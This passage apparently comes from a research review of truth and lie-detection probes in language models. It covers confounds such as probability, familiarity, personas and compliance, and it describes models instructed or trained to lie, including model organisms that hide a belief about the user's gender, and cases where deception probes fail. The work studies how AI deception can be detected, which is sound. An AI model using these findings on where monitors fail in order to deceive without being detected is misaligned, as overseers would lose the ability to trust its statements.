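The correlation between truth and probability changes sign in negated statements because "not" has little effect on which country the model predicts. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still ranks "France" as the most probable country, so the false sentence is more probable than a true one. Negated statements can therefore help test whether a probe tracks truth or probability. Affirmative statements are almost useless for this purpose, since a probe that tracked only probability could classify them nearly perfectly.

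Marks and Tegmark trained probes to detect probability, using text that was neither true nor false. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, including fragments of market reports and programming questions. Each passage ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart were accurate on Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were anti-correlated, roughly as expected from the table.

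Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of the text. The best support comes from probes that work on both affirmative and negated statements, because a probe for probability would get one of the two backwards. When probes trained only on affirmative statements reverse on negated ones, they may be tracking probability, the close association between a city and its country, or both. Negation can't separate these explanations because it reverses how both signals relate to truth.

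The experiment tests the probability of one word rather than of a whole sentence, because only the last token differs systematically between the two classes. The 100th most likely token can make a passage ungrammatical, whereas a false statement like "The city of Paris is in Japan" is still grammatical. A probe trained on these endings may therefore partly detect broken grammar.

Steering with the difference-in-means direction from these passages had already worked in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, its effect was 0.68 when making the model treat false Spanish translations as true but only 0.27 in reverse, compared with 0.95 for a truth direction fitted to cities and their negations. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why a direction that classified truth so poorly was so effective at changing the answers. Since truth and probability are closely correlated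 in the Spanish data, steering negated translations would have been a better test.

Baselines that use only the words of a text can't rule out that a probe is detecting how probable the text is. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that such a baseline scored 0.49 on the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, compared with 0.97 for the activation probes, but the baseline had no access to the probabilities the model computes.

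### Plausible events and plausible falsehoods

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared probes for plausibility more directly with the probability of whole sentences. They used sentences about events that were probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between the activations of matched sentences, and used the resulting direction to decide which sentence in a new pair belonged to which category. The simple rule they compared it with picked the sentence with the higher total log probability as the more plausible one.

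In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat the probability rule on every distinction, averaged across models and test sets. This was also true of pairs designed to be misleading. Some of these pairs used the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so token frequency could not have helped. Results for smaller models were much less clear, and there the probability rule was better at separating probable sentences from inconceivable ones. These tests measure plausibility, not truth, but they show that a model's activations can carry more reliable information about an event than the probability of the sentence describing it.

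A falsehood can also be plausible. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests truth probes on claims that people believed in earlier eras, and acknowledges that such probes "may track coherence or likelihood" instead of belief. It also reports that a probe separating formerly believed claims from claims considered false even then was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. This is some evidence that the two probes track different properties. But Ying and colleagues found that directions with a low cosine similarity can still rank statements in much the same way, so the angle alone doesn't rule out a shared signal.

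### Uncertainty as a proxy

A probe might also detect how uncertain the model is. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token and the sum runs over all of them. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and large when it spreads it over many. It differs from the probability of the word that actually follows. After "The city of Paris is in", a model may be almost certain of "France", so its entropy is low even if the next word turns out to be "Japan". If models tend to be less certain when they produce falsehoods, a lie detector could work by reading entropy alone.

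*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examined this possibility in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For the main dataset, system prompts told the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The experiment converted activations from each layer into next-token predictions and calculated their entropy, then removed the part of the probe's score that entropy could predict.

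The correlation between entropy and the probe's score never exceeded 0.454, so entropy explained at most about a fifth of the variation in the score. Removing the part predicted by entropy changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, whereas the AUROC of a probe that relied only on entropy would have fallen to about 0.5. This rules out entropy as the sole signal, but it is weaker evidence against partial reliance because the original AUROC was at least 0.998. With the two classes so far apart, a probe could lose a contributing signal and still rank nearly every example correctly. The experiment also concerns lies that the model was instructed to tell, so it doesn't show what a probe detects when a model processes someone else's false statement.

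### Familiar words and familiar names

There is little direct evidence on token frequency. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Azaria and Mitchell found that their truth probes also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. The correlation doesn't show how much of the probes' accuracy came from those properties.

Marks and Tegmark balanced the countries in their city dataset between true and false statements, so a probe can't separate the two using the frequency of a country's name alone. However, the probability of a country given a city remains strongly correlated with truth.

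Individual words can still prevent a method that uses no labels from finding truth. When Marks and Tegmark took activations at the last word of a statement instead of the full stop after it, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. The "eighty" clusters in the smallest LLaMA-2 model were similar, though they appeared even at the full stop.

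Familiarity with a person or place seems to matter more than the frequency of single tokens. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two models complete 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They divided the wrong answers by how strongly each depended on the subject's name, which they measured by blocking the attention that carries information about the name to the final token and checking how much the model's prediction changed. They classified an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. A typical case would be answering "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace.

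They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error and compared the probes with two simpler signals: the probability of the answer and the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. The table gives AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Errors not associated with the subject | Errors associated with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
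| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone did nearly as well as the probe on the easier errors. These occurred mostly with obscure subjects, making up 94% of answers about the least popular subjects and 34% of answers about the most popular. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the model had much information about the subject, even if it couldn't detect whether the answer was right. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge.

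The associated errors are a demanding test because the researchers selected only errors that depend on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does. This puts a probe that treats strong recall as a sign of truth at a disadvantage. The probe still scored 0.69 on these errors, while probability and popularity did no better than guessing. Some information about correctness apparently remains, but not enough for a dependable lie detector. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, with the probe's score falling from 0.92 to 0.63.

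In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tried to vary familiarity while holding word patterns constant. They used statements about fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, and about places with invented names, such as Norminsk. They retrained a truth probe with one of these groups relabelled as true, then counted how many real truths it stopped classifying as true. In a parallel experiment, they put the statements into a prompt and asked the model for its own judgments.

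Across 21 models, the unfamiliar statements generally caused more true statements to stop being classified as true than the fictional ones did, and the effect was clearest in the prompted judgments. One set of invented statements matched the fictional ones in its bigrams, or adjacent pairs of text units, so unusual letter or word patterns probably don't explain the difference. The experiment shows that familiarity affects how easily the boundary around truth moves, but not that an ordinary truth probe detects familiarity, because relabelling changes what the probe has to learn.

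A rare fact may also be harder to probe because the model has learned it less well. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear representations of factual relations form once the terms involved reach a certain frequency in the training data. Below that threshold, a probe could fail even if it tracked only the intended property.

### Known facts in altered wording

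Probes often become less accurate when researchers reword the statements. One explanation is that the probe depends on the phrasing of its training data. In that case, the new activations still distinguish true from false, and a probe trained on the new wording should work. The other explanation is that the model represents the reworded fact less well. Retraining would then help much less, and the model's own answers should also become less accurate.

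Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained and tested each probe on text with the same kind of alteration, which makes the first explanation much less likely for their results. They added typing errors or stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models with a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True), which asks the model whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two replies.

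To measure how far the altered text was from familiar text, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is only a proxy, since most developers don't publish their training data. For OLMo, whose data are public, it had a correlation of −0.69 with the frequency of the statements' six-token sequences in the training text. Repeating the analysis with those frequencies also gave a decline.

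Before the changes, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B on simple true and false statements. Haller and colleagues summarised the decline as a standardised slope of AUROC against perplexity, so a more negative slope means a faster decline. The slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True).

These slopes don't show that the probes read probability. The alterations make both true and false statements less probable. If a probe read probability and every score fell by the same amount, the ranking of the statements and the AUROC would stay the same. A lower AUROC means that true and false statements have become harder to separate. The model's own judgments, measured by P(True) without a trained probe, also got worse, which supports the explanation that the model represents the altered facts less well.

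Ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the decline. Haller and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and kept those that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original form. The decline was steeper on these questions, with a slope of −0.67 for both P(True) and the neural network, compared with −0.59 and −0.53 on the full set. The check doesn't establish that the model could still answer the questions after the changes, because a few typing errors in a short sentence can make a name unrecognisable.

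The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest slope for the neural network, at −1.53, compared with only −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. P(True), by contrast, became slightly more robust with size in the Llama models. The 70B slope is hard to interpret because the study tried only six of the model's 80 layers: 16, 20, 24, 28 and two of the last eight. Most of the middle went untested. The researchers also chose the layer that worked best on the original text, although altered text might need more processing before a probe can read its truth. Tests with negation have already shown that a probe can fail at one layer and succeed a few layers later.

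Perplexity also can't account for all the results. It tracked the decline in AUROC for typing errors, punctuation and word order, but translation reduced the AUROC sharply without making the text measurably less probable. Negation left both perplexity and the activation probes' scores about the same. These probes were trained on data that included negated statements, which supports the view that earlier probes failed on "not" because their training sets were narrow. The topics with the most familiar wording weren't always the most robust. Probes for US history declined sharply, while those for electrical engineering remained robust despite a higher initial perplexity.

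### Paraphrases and writing styles

A much larger drop appears in a study of models fine-tuned on wrong answers. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made two copies of each of five models, then fine-tuned one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari then used a linear probe to tell the two copies' activations apart. The original questions came from TruthfulQA, and the paraphrases replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or translated the question into another language and back. The table gives AUROC for four of the models.

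| Model | Original questions | MMLU questions | Replaced words | New structure | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.000 | 0.913 | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

The rest of the table casts doubt on Zolfaghari's conclusion that the direction depends heavily on the surface phrasing of the questions. In three of these models, the probes transferred almost perfectly to MMLU questions, which differ in both wording and subject. Replacing a few words also did about as much damage as translating the whole question into another language and back, whereas a probe tied to phrasing should do worse as the wording changes more.

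Traces left by fine-tuning could also explain the result. Probes distinguished two copies trained on random, unrelated subsets of data with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, so any fine-tuning leaves a recognisable trace. Zolfaghari found that this trace was nearly perpendicular to the direction separating correct from incorrect training, but removing it still made the probes less confident. The copies used for the paraphrase test may also have had different fine-tuning settings, because the original computing environment was lost. If the probe relied partly on traces specific to the first copies, it would work on MMLU and fail on the paraphrases, as it did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about truth probes, which must separate true and false statements within one model.

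*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested Gemma 3 lie-detection probes on text in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and Shakespearean English. Probes trained on neutral text fell to an average AUROC of 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 in the 27-billion-parameter one. When the training data included four of the styles, the probes scored 0.979 and 0.983, respectively, on the other four.

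The problem here was the narrow training data, because the activations still contained a signal that a better-trained probe could use in styles absent from its training. The larger model's apparent weakness also disappeared. It is less certain that the signal was dishonesty. The system prompts telling the models to lie appeared in every style, and in the main dataset between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have been correct. A probe that detected the instruction to lie would have done well on all of these answers.

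## Whose belief the probe reads

A probe can find a real representation of truth and still misclassify statements, because that representation may depend on context. To predict what a flat-earther will write next, a model has to represent which claims that writer accepts, and it may use the same direction for this as for ordinary facts. A probe on that direction would work well on isolated statements, where no speaker disputes the facts, but fail once the model took on a character with false beliefs. The label-free probes that recovered Alice's opinion instead of a review's sentiment may have been detecting a speaker's beliefs in this way.

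### Scores that shift with earlier text

The 2024 study *Truth-value judgment in language models* examined how a preceding sentence changes a truth score. In a typical example, the premise that December falls in New York's winter came before the hypothesis that New York's days are shortest in December. The text called the premise correct or incorrect.

The score for the hypothesis H could reflect several kinds of belief. A prior belief, P(H), does not depend on the premise Q. A conditional belief, P(H | Q), assumes that what the text says about Q is true, so if the text calls Q incorrect, Q no longer supports H. A marginal belief depends on the model's own belief about Q, so it should be the same whether the text affirms or denies Q.

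On school science questions, a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B gave hypotheses that followed from a premise an average probability of 0.75 when the text called the premise correct and 0.61 when the text called it incorrect. For hypotheses that the premise contradicted, the averages were 0.25 and 0.39. The probe's output therefore depended on what the text said about the premise, which would not happen if the probe read only a prior or marginal belief.

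The probe also responded to premises that should have made no difference. When the researchers replaced a premise with random characters, the score typically moved 0.89 times as far as it had with the real premise. With an unrelated premise, the figure was 0.85. Training the probe on hypotheses that came with premises reduced these figures to 0.43 and 0.56. All four figures include movement in either direction, so irrelevant text may have added noise without pushing the scores consistently towards "true" or "false".

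The researchers found no layer where a probe was both accurate and unaffected by the premise. If the models also represent a sentence's truth independently of context, these probes didn't find that representation. In Llama-2-13B, shifting a premise's activation from true towards false lowered the score of an entailed hypothesis by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the model uses the direction to carry conclusions from one sentence to the next. If so, some dependence on context is part of the direction's function.

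### Instructions to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. The deceptive prompt described the model as a dishonest assistant and told it to answer incorrectly. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% with the neutral prompt to 10% with the deceptive one.

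Probes could predict the model's answer under all three prompts. Long and colleagues infer that the middle layers still represent the facts and that later layers switch the output. However, they trained separate probes for each prompt and read the activation just before the answer. Under the deceptive prompt, a probe would be equally accurate whether it read the fact and reversed it or read the answer the model was about to give.

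They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from many thousands. In the Llama model, the average features under the truthful and neutral prompts were nearly identical, while the deceptive prompt changed them sharply, mostly between layers 10 and 16. A few features were active almost only under one kind of instruction. But the prompts contain words such as "dishonest" and "deceptive", so these features may represent the instruction rather than the falsity of any answer.

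### Changes over a conversation

A truth score can also reverse without an instruction to lie. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction to Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions. They measured how well it separated right from wrong answers by

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the false one. A negative margin means that the false answers score higher overall.

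Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The margin on other science questions then became negative. A direction trained only on ordinary questions may have been tracking the answer expected of the model, which is usually the true one. To prevent this, the researchers added opposite-day prompts to the training data and labelled the answers by whether they were actually true.

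The improved direction still reversed during longer conversations. In one, scripted in advance and replayed to the model, the assistant began by describing the power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The probe still separated right from wrong answers on general science, but it ranked the false answers higher on questions about chakras. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

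Further experiments suggest that the scores change because of the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores switched depending on which side was speaking. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had very little effect on the scores, although it also filled the context with false claims. The study used only a few conversations, and some of its questions, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, have no agreed answer, though this is less of a problem for the questions about chakras.

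### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues tested more directly whether lie detectors respond to the facts or to the current speaker's beliefs. They wrote system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation, for 15 "anti-factual" personas. Five were real-world types such as a flat-earther, five were fictional, such as a Party member from *1984*, and five were historical, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer. The prompts named the persona without listing its beliefs, as in "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist."

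Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as the relevant persona, which produced 8,916 responses. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the persona. An automated judge made the first selection, and one of the researchers checked it by hand.

Most of the probes rebuilt from earlier work seemed to do well on Llama, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false answer followed a persona prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt alone. Several of the probes were trained on data with the same flaw, in which an instruction to be honest or dishonest revealed the label.

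The remedy was to put both answers after the same persona prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated which answer was true. In one example, the same conspiracy-theorist prompt precedes both the assistant's statement that the Moon landing was real and the persona's claim that the government filmed it on a Hollywood set.

This completely changed the results for some probes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had trained a probe on the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether its last message was a lie. On Llama, this probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it rated the true answer as the lie more often than not. Unfamiliar text doesn't explain the drop, because the same probe scored 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant prompt instead.

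### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Under a persona prompt, the true answer is less probable than the false one, contradicts what the persona believes, and does not fit the role the model was told to play. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each property, in which relying on that property always gives the wrong answer.

The likelihood test used a quiz in which false answers earned points. The earlier rounds showed the model answering mostly incorrectly, followed by a new round with the question of whether 11 is a prime number. The model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in every pair.

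The test for persona belief introduced characters such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13. The prompt explicitly allowed the reply to agree or disagree with her, so the true answer, 42, contradicted her belief without disobeying an instruction.

The compliance test was the earlier bracket test, in which only the wrong sum followed the formatting rule. Some items required square brackets and others round ones, so a probe couldn't succeed by always scoring one shape higher.

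The table gives the AUROC of selected probes on Llama 3.3 70B. "Separate prompts" means each answer followed the prompt that produced it.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Plain facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
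| "Did you lie?" follow-up | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of 0.070 for plain facts is surprising because that probe's training data contained no instructions to obey or break, so compliance can't have been correlated with its labels. A better explanation is that the truth and compliance directions overlap inside the model. Training as an assistant teaches models to be honest, so writing a falsehood is itself a kind of disobedience, and von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the model may represent falsehood and disobedience in similar ways. A probe trained on cases where truth and compliance conflict could learn to avoid the overlap.

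The same training data can also produce very different probes in different models. The chat-format facts probe scored 0.791 for persona belief on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4, so a detector that passes on one model needs to be retested on others. Each test contains only 100 or 200 true answers, and its items closely resemble one another. One feature could therefore decide every item in the same way, which may be why so many scores are near 0 or 1.

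### Training on forced-opposite questions

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, shown in the last row of the table, on true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, and on "forced-opposite" questions. In one of these questions, the system prompt instructs the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. They inserted each possible answer and labelled "Yes" as honest because it is correct. On the forced-opposite questions, the models assigned more than 99% of the probability to the instructed false answer, so the probe could not use likelihood or obedience to identify the true one.

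On Llama, the new probe scored 0.976 with shared personas. The researchers also added its components one at a time, which shows where the improvement came from:

| Version | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, read at the last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end-of-turn token instead | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

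The last row combines the forced-opposite questions with only the statements about cities and Spanish translations. Most of the gain on personas came from reading the activation after the reply had ended. The forced-opposite questions added a smaller gain on personas but produced nearly all of the improvement on compliance.

The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are weak evidence of a general truth direction because the training data contained the same conflicts as those tests. The persona results are more informative because no such personas appeared in training. The probe reached 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4 with shared personas. It did worst on fictional characters, falling to 0.693 for a British wizard on Gemma 3. This may be because the models' training data included so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them are hard to separate from facts about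 the real one.

A probe could pass all three tests and still fail with personas. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance, but only 0.171 with shared personas. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounds they haven't identified. The follow-up question may be one, because the model answers it while still in character. A model playing a conspiracy theorist might well admit to lying after saying that the Moon landing was real. Nora's belief, by contrast, appears in a prompt that allows disagreement, so the model may never have adopted it. If so, the persona-belief test could present too weak a version of the confound it is meant to detect.

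Forced-opposite training may not be enough in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy on Gemma 3 27B, and their direction still reversed as the conversation developed. Von Klinski and colleagues tested single questions and left longer exchanges to future work. Their probe also reads different tokens from the earlier one, so it is unclear whether it would be more reliable in longer conversations.

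### Whether role-playing models believe what they say

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that a model can play a historical figure convincingly while its truth scores hardly change. One test claim for a model playing Darwin was that light travels through the "luminiferous aether", which is false but was widely believed in his time. The researchers compared claims like this with false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected.

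The probe's scores were scaled so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. Prompting alone raised the scores of claims from the persona's era relative to matched false claims for all 15 personas, but the era claims still scored much closer to the ordinary false statements than to the true ones.

The researchers also trained models in ways that might change their beliefs more deeply. The lightest method used 300 answers written in character. "Open Character Training" used a written account of the character's outlook, then trained the model on its own descriptions of itself as that character. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, here bad medical advice, behaves badly much more widely. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

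| Training | Rise in truth score | False claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern beliefs from the persona's era. In the last row, the rise is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities, while the percentages cover a wider mix of false claims, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The behavioural results still suggest that a model trained only on in-character answers gives up the character's false beliefs easily, often while staying in character. Individual truth scores correlated weakly with whether a persona model defended a claim (average correlation 0.21).

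This study conflicts with the persona results less than it seems to. Its probes were trained on plain facts. On the same Llama model, the plain-facts probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested also favoured the true answer under a shared persona, scoring 0.607 and 0.885. The probes that reversed were trained on honest and dishonest instructions or on a follow-up question. So in Llama, probes trained on facts seem to follow the persona less. This isn't true of every model, since the chat-format version of the plain-facts probe fell to 0.215 on Gemma 4.

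Von Klinski and colleagues also point out that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* mostly scored claims placed in the user's message, while their own study scored replies that the models had written. A model in character might treat a claim differently when it makes the claim itself. However, the role-play study reports similar results for claims placed in the assistant's reply, so the position of the text is probably not the whole explanation.

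### Agreeing with the user

A model may also change its answer without taking on a character. In the sycophancy experiment by Ying and colleagues, the model first answered a science or mathematics question on its own. A user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, then asked the same question and suggested an answer. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes for ordinary truth had performed close to chance on these cases.

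Assistant training seems partly responsible. In Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction reached an AUROC of 0.74 on the changed answers before assistant training. After it, they reached 0.59 and 0.62. Ying and colleagues conclude that this training moves the representation of sycophantic answers away from that of other falsehoods, which may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

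A model that switches to an expert's answer isn't necessarily lying. It might treat the expert's opinion as evidence and represent the new answer as more likely to be true. In that case, a truth probe should not flag the new answer as a lie. The experiment uses the model's first answer as its belief and can't detect whether that belief changed.

To find out how more and less general directions coexist, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process several times. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate on every domain. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that worked well in one domain and were close to chance in the others. Some directions worked in several domains but not all. A probe trained on a single domain probably reads a mixture of these, so it may work on new topics and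 still fail when there is a new reason for saying something false.

### Lies that are trained in

The lies that matter most for safety might come from training rather than from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues studied this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. One always assumed the user was female. It used feminine forms for the user when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

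Such a model is lying only if it believes the opposite of what it says. It might instead have learned the denial as a reflex, or come to believe it. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected new tasks that didn't ask about it. Models given a belief about the user's gender relied on it in 60% of new cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B.

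They compared 13 of these models with models that had only been prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
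| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. The probe for honest and dishonest instructions still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but few lies scored above the threshold.

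To separate the effect of training from the effect of the subject, Cooney and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to keep the user's gender secret. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these models, so the training probably caused its later failure. The other two detectors were near chance even on these models, so they apparently didn't work on this kind of lie at all.

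Another language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained-in lies. This result overstates how well that method works, because the researchers selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular. To show that a model is lying, they first have to detect its real belief, so their test can't include lies that leave no detectable trace.

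In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by asking what a model knows. They studied cases in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question it had already shown it could answer. They first built persona directions by subtracting the average activation of honest roles from that of deceptive ones. These directions mainly tracked the wording of a denial. Among replies from Llama 3.3 70B that read exactly "I do not know the answer," none of the persona directions separated lies from honest denials better than random directions did.

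They then compared questions the models could answer with questions nobody could answer, and inserted the same denials after both. The resulting "knowledge direction" separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. The wording can't explain that result, although the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. On models trained to conceal the user's gender, the direction did only slightly better than the random range on Llama and no better on Mistral. Even a good knowledge direction would detect only lies about what the model knows, and would not show whether a persona believes its own claims.

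### Which belief counts as the model's

Whether some of these probes have failed depends on whose belief counts as the model's. Von Klinski and colleagues use what they call the default belief, the answer the helpful assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They checked consistency by sampling five answers to each question. By their definition, a model playing a Ptolemaic astronomer lies when it says that the Sun goes round the Earth. They chose this definition because a user who reads the claim is misinformed whatever led the model to write it.

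Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model, in that context, believes to be false. They accept that some role-play prompts may lead a model to sincerely believe the false statement, in which case it would not be lying. On this view, a probe that follows the astronomer's beliefs could be working correctly.

Changing whose belief defines the labels can turn a poor score into a good one. In the shared-persona data, every true answer contradicts the persona's belief and every false answer agrees with it, so labelling the answers by that belief instead of by truth reverses every label. The "Did you lie?" probe's score of 0.171 on Gemma 4 then becomes 1 − 0.171 = 0.829, which would be respectable for a probe meant to read the current speaker's beliefs.

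Researchers have trained probes on opposite labels for very similar situations. In one of their datasets, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and labelled true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. In their forced-opposite questions, von Klinski and colleagues labelled the true answer as honest, although the prompt demanded a false one. Both groups' probes worked well on their own labels. The activations evidently contain enough information to fit either set of labels, so high accuracy can't show which set matches the model's belief, or whether the model has a single belief at all.

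The default-belief definition has limits. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the assistant answered incorrectly, so the default belief and the truth are the same throughout their data. To tell them apart, researchers would need questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong. The definition also doesn't apply to base models, which have no default assistant, even though truth probes work on them. Finally, if further training taught the assistant to repeat a falsehood consistently and without any incentive, that falsehood would become the new default belief, and a detector that followed the definition would no longer classify it as a lie.

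A monitor for false information could judge statements against the original assistant's beliefs, whatever role the model is playing. To detect deliberate deception, researchers would need to know which belief the model is acting on at the time, and the assistant's usual answer may not show that. Researchers who probe for preferences also have to choose whose to read, since preferences can differ between personas too.

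## Morality and preference: value, sentiment, topic or compliance

People usually describe good acts in pleasant words and bad acts in unpleasant ones, so a direction fitted to examples of good and bad may capture sentiment instead of value. This is less of a problem for truth probes, because a sentence like "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false without being unpleasant. Some researchers avoid disputes over moral labels by fitting a direction to the model's own choices, but those choices change with the persona the model adopts, much as the model's apparent beliefs do.

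### A moral direction in sentence embeddings

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, reported the first "moral direction" in a transformer. They used a version of BERT, an early model trained to fill in missing words. This version had been trained further to turn a sentence into a single vector, called a sentence embedding. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into template questions such as "Should I lie?" and averaged the embeddings for each verb. The first component from PCA on these averages explained 25.64% of the variation, and they took it as the moral direction.

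To test the direction, the researchers asked 29 students and 234 people recruited online to answer similar questions with "yes" or "no". The direction's scores correlated with the two groups' answers at 0.78 and 0.79. In the table, all scores run from −1 to 1.

| Phrase | Moral direction | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
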